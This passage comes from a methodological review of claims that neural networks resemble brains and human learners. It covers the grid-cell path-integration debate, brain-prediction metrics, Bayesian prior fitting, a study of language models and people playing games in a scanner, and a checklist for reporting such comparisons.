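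Designers make such an output by subtracting a wide bump of activity from a narrow one, and the bumps' relative heights matter a great deal. The earlier papers described two bumps of equal height. These cancel at the centre, and networks trained with them formed no grids. The published code instead scaled the bumps to have the same total activity. If the wide bump is twice as wide in both directions, it is then a quarter as high, so the value at the centre is 0.75 times the narrow bump's height.

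The output code also determined the spacing of the grids, which grew with the width of the bumps. Rodents have several sets of grid cells, each with a spacing about 1.4 times that of the set before it, but nearly every network had only one set. When Schaeffer and colleagues made the outputs more like real place cells, with different sizes and several active spots each, the networks still tracked position well but no longer formed grids.

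### The replies about grid cells

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023), in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, defend the link between path integration and grids. They agree that the output code and a rule that a unit's activity can't be negative are both essential, but describe them as simple constraints that are plausible for a brain. According to their theory, an output with a suppressed ring favours wave patterns of one length. Three such waves at angles of 60 degrees combine into a triangular grid, and the rule against negative activity favours this grid over a square one.

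Sorscher and colleagues found that the units in one well-known network from 2018 were no more grid-like than smoothed random noise. With their own two constraints, three very different networks all developed triangular grids, including one that did no path integration.

In a further reply, *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) argue that this result supports their own view. They reason that if a network forms grids without any information about movement, the theory explains how the outputs affect a network, not how path integration does. They also tested new code from Sorscher's group that produced square grids from simple place-like outputs. Those grids depended on randomly switching off many units during training and on particular training settings. Without these choices, the grids vanished, but the network tracked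 position as well as before.

Both sides therefore agree that the grids depend on the output code, but disagree about whether the brain has anything like it. In their review of the field, *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, Dorrell and Whittington (2026) conclude that the special code fits recorded place cells less well than a simple bump does. They are less concerned that the special code works only with particular settings, since the brain might use those settings.

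Grid cells probably do serve path integration, although the networks that made this claim famous were poor evidence for it. The best evidence comes from animals. Dorrell and Whittington describe an experiment in which removing one kind of receptor disrupted grid cells, left other position-sensitive cells intact and made animals worse at path integration. They argue that path integration best explains the grids when combined with two other requirements, an accurate code for position and efficient use of neurons.

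Later models put the necessary assumption elsewhere. *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization* (2023) builds it into how the network updates its representation of position, so that equal steps across the floor produce equal changes in the network's activity. In *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026), grid-like and place-like units develop together in one network. The grids appeared with every set of random starting weights and persisted without the movement signal, but disappeared after a change to another component. Reporting both outcomes shows readers which assumptions the result needs.

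### Predicting brain activity

In 2021, Aran Nayebi and colleagues reported another apparent success for the disputed networks, which could predict recordings from the grid-cell area of a mouse's brain almost as well as recordings from other mice could. For these predictions, researchers fit a weighted sum of the network's internal values to each recorded response, then test the fit on other data. Because the weights are fitted to brain recordings, a network can do well simply by providing a rich set of values to combine.

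Schaeffer and colleagues measured this richness with the participation ratio:

(λ<sub>1</sub> + λ<sub>2</sub> + …)<sup>2</sup> / (λ<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup> + λ<sub>2</sub><sup>2</sup> + …)

Each λ is the amount of variation along one independent direction of the network's activity. The ratio is 10 if ten directions vary equally, and close to 1 if one direction has nearly all the variation, however many units the network has. Networks with higher ratios predicted the mouse recordings better, and two other groups found similar relationships for vision in monkeys and hearing in people. Schaeffer and colleagues caution that this is only a correlation. The correlation does suggest an explanation for why networks with few grid cells predicted a grid-cell area so well.

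Untrained networks can also predict brain activity. In 2025, Atlas Kazemian and colleagues reported in *Convolutional architectures are cortex-aligned de novo* that convolutional networks with random weights could predict much of how the visual cortex of monkeys and people responds to pictures. The networks had to combine information from neighbouring positions while greatly increasing the number of different filters. Adding units to other architectures helped much less, so having many units was not enough.

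This match is evidence about architecture, but designers had borrowed that architecture from the brain. Kunihiko Fukushima based a forerunner of convolutional networks on David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's discoveries about the visual cortex of cats. Part of the resemblance therefore comes from biological knowledge that engineers built in decades ago. The resemblance is also incomplete, because a convolutional network uses identical copies of each filter across the image, while neurons have no known way to copy their connections across the visual field.

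Comparing trained and untrained versions of one network separates the effect of training from that of the architecture. *Representations of regular and irregular shapes by deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) made this comparison using recordings of 119 neurons from a high-level visual area in monkeys. Networks with random weights resembled the neurons less than trained ones did, and the difference appeared in the deeper layers. *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months* made the same comparison using brain scans of infants who looked at 36 images.

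The method also works for behaviour. In *Unraveling the complexity of rat object vision requires a full convolutional network* (2025), an untrained network's pattern of successes and failures in recognising objects that moved, turned and changed size became more like that of rats with each successive layer. A researcher who had tested only the trained network might have attributed the whole match to training.

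### Priors chosen to fit people's answers

Designers of Bayesian models have similar freedom, because they choose the prior. Matt Jones and Bradley Love (2011) and Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis (2012) argued that psychologists often choose it after seeing how people behave, which makes a good match almost inevitable.

For example, suppose people see a coin land heads three times in a row and judge the chance of heads on the next flip to be 60%. A simple Bayesian model starts as if it had already seen *a* heads and *a* tails, so its answer is

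(3 + a) / (3 + 2a)

The model's answer is 80% with *a* = 1, which doesn't match, but exactly 60% with *a* = 6, which does. Because *a* can be any positive number, the model could have matched any answer between 50% and 100%. The match by itself is therefore no evidence that people reason this way.

Bowers and Davis called such Bayesian accounts "just-so stories" and complained that modellers rarely check whether a simpler, non-Bayesian method fits the same data. Jones and Love objected that many of the models ignore how the mind or brain carries out the calculation, and they wanted modellers to pay more attention to this and to where the priors come from.

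Thomas Griffiths, Nick Chater and other modellers replied that their critics had confused a general framework with the specific models built in it. No experiment can refute the framework, just as none can refute a programming language, but each model makes predictions that can fail. In the coin example, a model that fixes *a* at 6 predicts that after ten heads in a row people will put the chance of another head at 16/22, or 73%, so the model is wrong if they answer 95%.

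Modellers can also measure a prior independently. In 2006 Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum asked people questions such as how much a film would make in total, given its takings so far. They took the prior from the real distribution of film takings rather than from people's answers, and for most questions, people's typical guesses were close to the model's. Bayesian Program Learning, the program that recognises handwritten letters, similarly learned much of its prior from other alphabets.

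The modellers also replied that their models usually describe the problem people face and what a good solution would be, not the steps in the brain. This answers part of Jones and Love's objection, but when a model doesn't describe those steps, a match can't support the claim that people and the machine use the same process.

### Reasoning models and players in a scanner

Botos and colleagues compared several of these kinds of evidence in one study, *Reason to Play*. In it, 32 people each learned six games while a scanner recorded their brain activity. Each game had nine levels, and people spent 60 seconds on each level whether or not they won. Eight language models played the same games from text that listed each object's colour and position. The models wrote out their reasoning before each move and advanced to the next level after two wins in a row. To make the records comparable, the researchers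 later applied the same two-win rule to the human games.

The language models needed about as many steps as people to win a level for the first time, but this measure leaves out levels a player never won. People won 75% of their levels, and the models won between 11% and 65%. An appendix gives the models' rates as 50% to 87%, probably because it counts only the levels they reached. A model that wins a few levels at a human pace and then gets stuck can look human-like by step count.

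The ranking also changes after the first win. The language models resembled people more than EMPA did while discovering how to win, but EMPA was closer to people once a level had been won. People took a median of 32 steps to win the same level again, EMPA took 34 and the language models took 45 to 88. Some language models repeated their first winning route exactly, even when they had already described a shorter one.

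Without reasoning, the models played much worse, winning only 13% to 31% of levels. DeepSeek V3.2, the most successful model with reasoning, dropped from 65% to 18%. But the brain comparison left reasoning out. The researchers gave each model the game states that a person had seen, recorded the model's internal values before it produced any output, and used them to predict that person's brain activity on other levels.

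In visual areas, the best language models' predictions correlated with the recorded brain activity at about 0.07 to 0.10, while the best game-playing network stayed below 0.015. A correlation of 0.10 accounts for about 1% of the variation, but brain scans are noisy, and earlier studies of people listening to stories found similar values. The researchers couldn't estimate the highest possible correlation because that requires repeated recordings of the same events, and no two people played alike. On one game level, half of the players had made a unique series of moves by the fourth step.

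Some of the controls address the problems with earlier brain comparisons. The trained language models' predictions were 6.4 to 6.9 times as good as those of copies with random weights. The researchers also reduced nearly all the programs' internal values to the same number of components, which makes it less likely that the language models scored higher just because they had more values to combine.

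In other controls, adding hints about the games to the instructions made little difference to the predictions, and so did halving the record of earlier play. Botos and colleagues conclude that the models and the brain represent the current state of the game in similar ways, and that the result doesn't extend to learning or planning.

The learners' starting knowledge remained very different, as the table shows.

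| Learner | Form of the game | Help before the first level |
|---|---|---|
| People | Coloured squares on a screen | Everyday life and probably other video games; instructions that colours reveal nothing about the rules |
| Language models | Text with colours and positions | Pretraining on large bodies of text; a general description of such games and hints about finding rules |
| EMPA | A list of objects | The full vocabulary of rules and a simulator |
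| Double DQN | A separate grid for each kind of object | Random weights, with settings chosen from 256 combinations for each game |
| EfficientZero | A separate grid for each kind of object | The same kind of search for settings, plus three easier practice levels for each game |

Botos and colleagues acknowledge that they could not control what the language models had learned from text. The games' rules are also in a public code repository, so the models may have read them. However, replacing names such as "key" with colours would have made the games harder to recognise. Newly written games would reduce this uncertainty. Researchers could also remove the hints from the models' instructions or give the same hints to people.

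### What a report should state

A sound report of a comparison between people and machines states the following and, where possible, tests how much each one mattered.

| Subject | What to state | How to test its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | What each learner receives and how often, including any objects that someone has already separated | Give the machine raw input, or give people the processed version |
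| Architecture | Built-in assumptions about position, symmetry, objects or time | Test the same network with random weights, and a similar one without the assumption |
| Domain rules | Any rules, simulator or vocabulary of concepts | Remove them, or use tasks that the vocabulary can't describe |
| Earlier data | Pretraining, altered copies, practice on similar tasks, and whether the test was public | Train a copy without those data, or write new tasks |
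| Tools | Memory, code, instructions and extra attempts | Run the same model with and without each one |
| Human instructions and experience | What the researchers told people, how long people had, what they had done before and how many gave up | Give both learners the same instructions, and mask familiar cues |

Schaeffer and colleagues add that researchers should report when a resemblance fails to appear as well as when it does, including in settings they tried and abandoned. In one of their searches, a single run out of 1,086 produced better grids than the special output code usually did, and two others that differed only in their random starting point failed. A paper that reported only the successful run would have been accurate but misleading.

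Removing components one at a time can also understate their importance, because they may overlap, as VARC's assumptions about pictures seemed to. Removing them together as well as one at a time would reveal such overlaps. Outside researchers can't run some tests, such as retraining a company's model without part of its data. Their reports should then state that the effect of earlier data is unknown.
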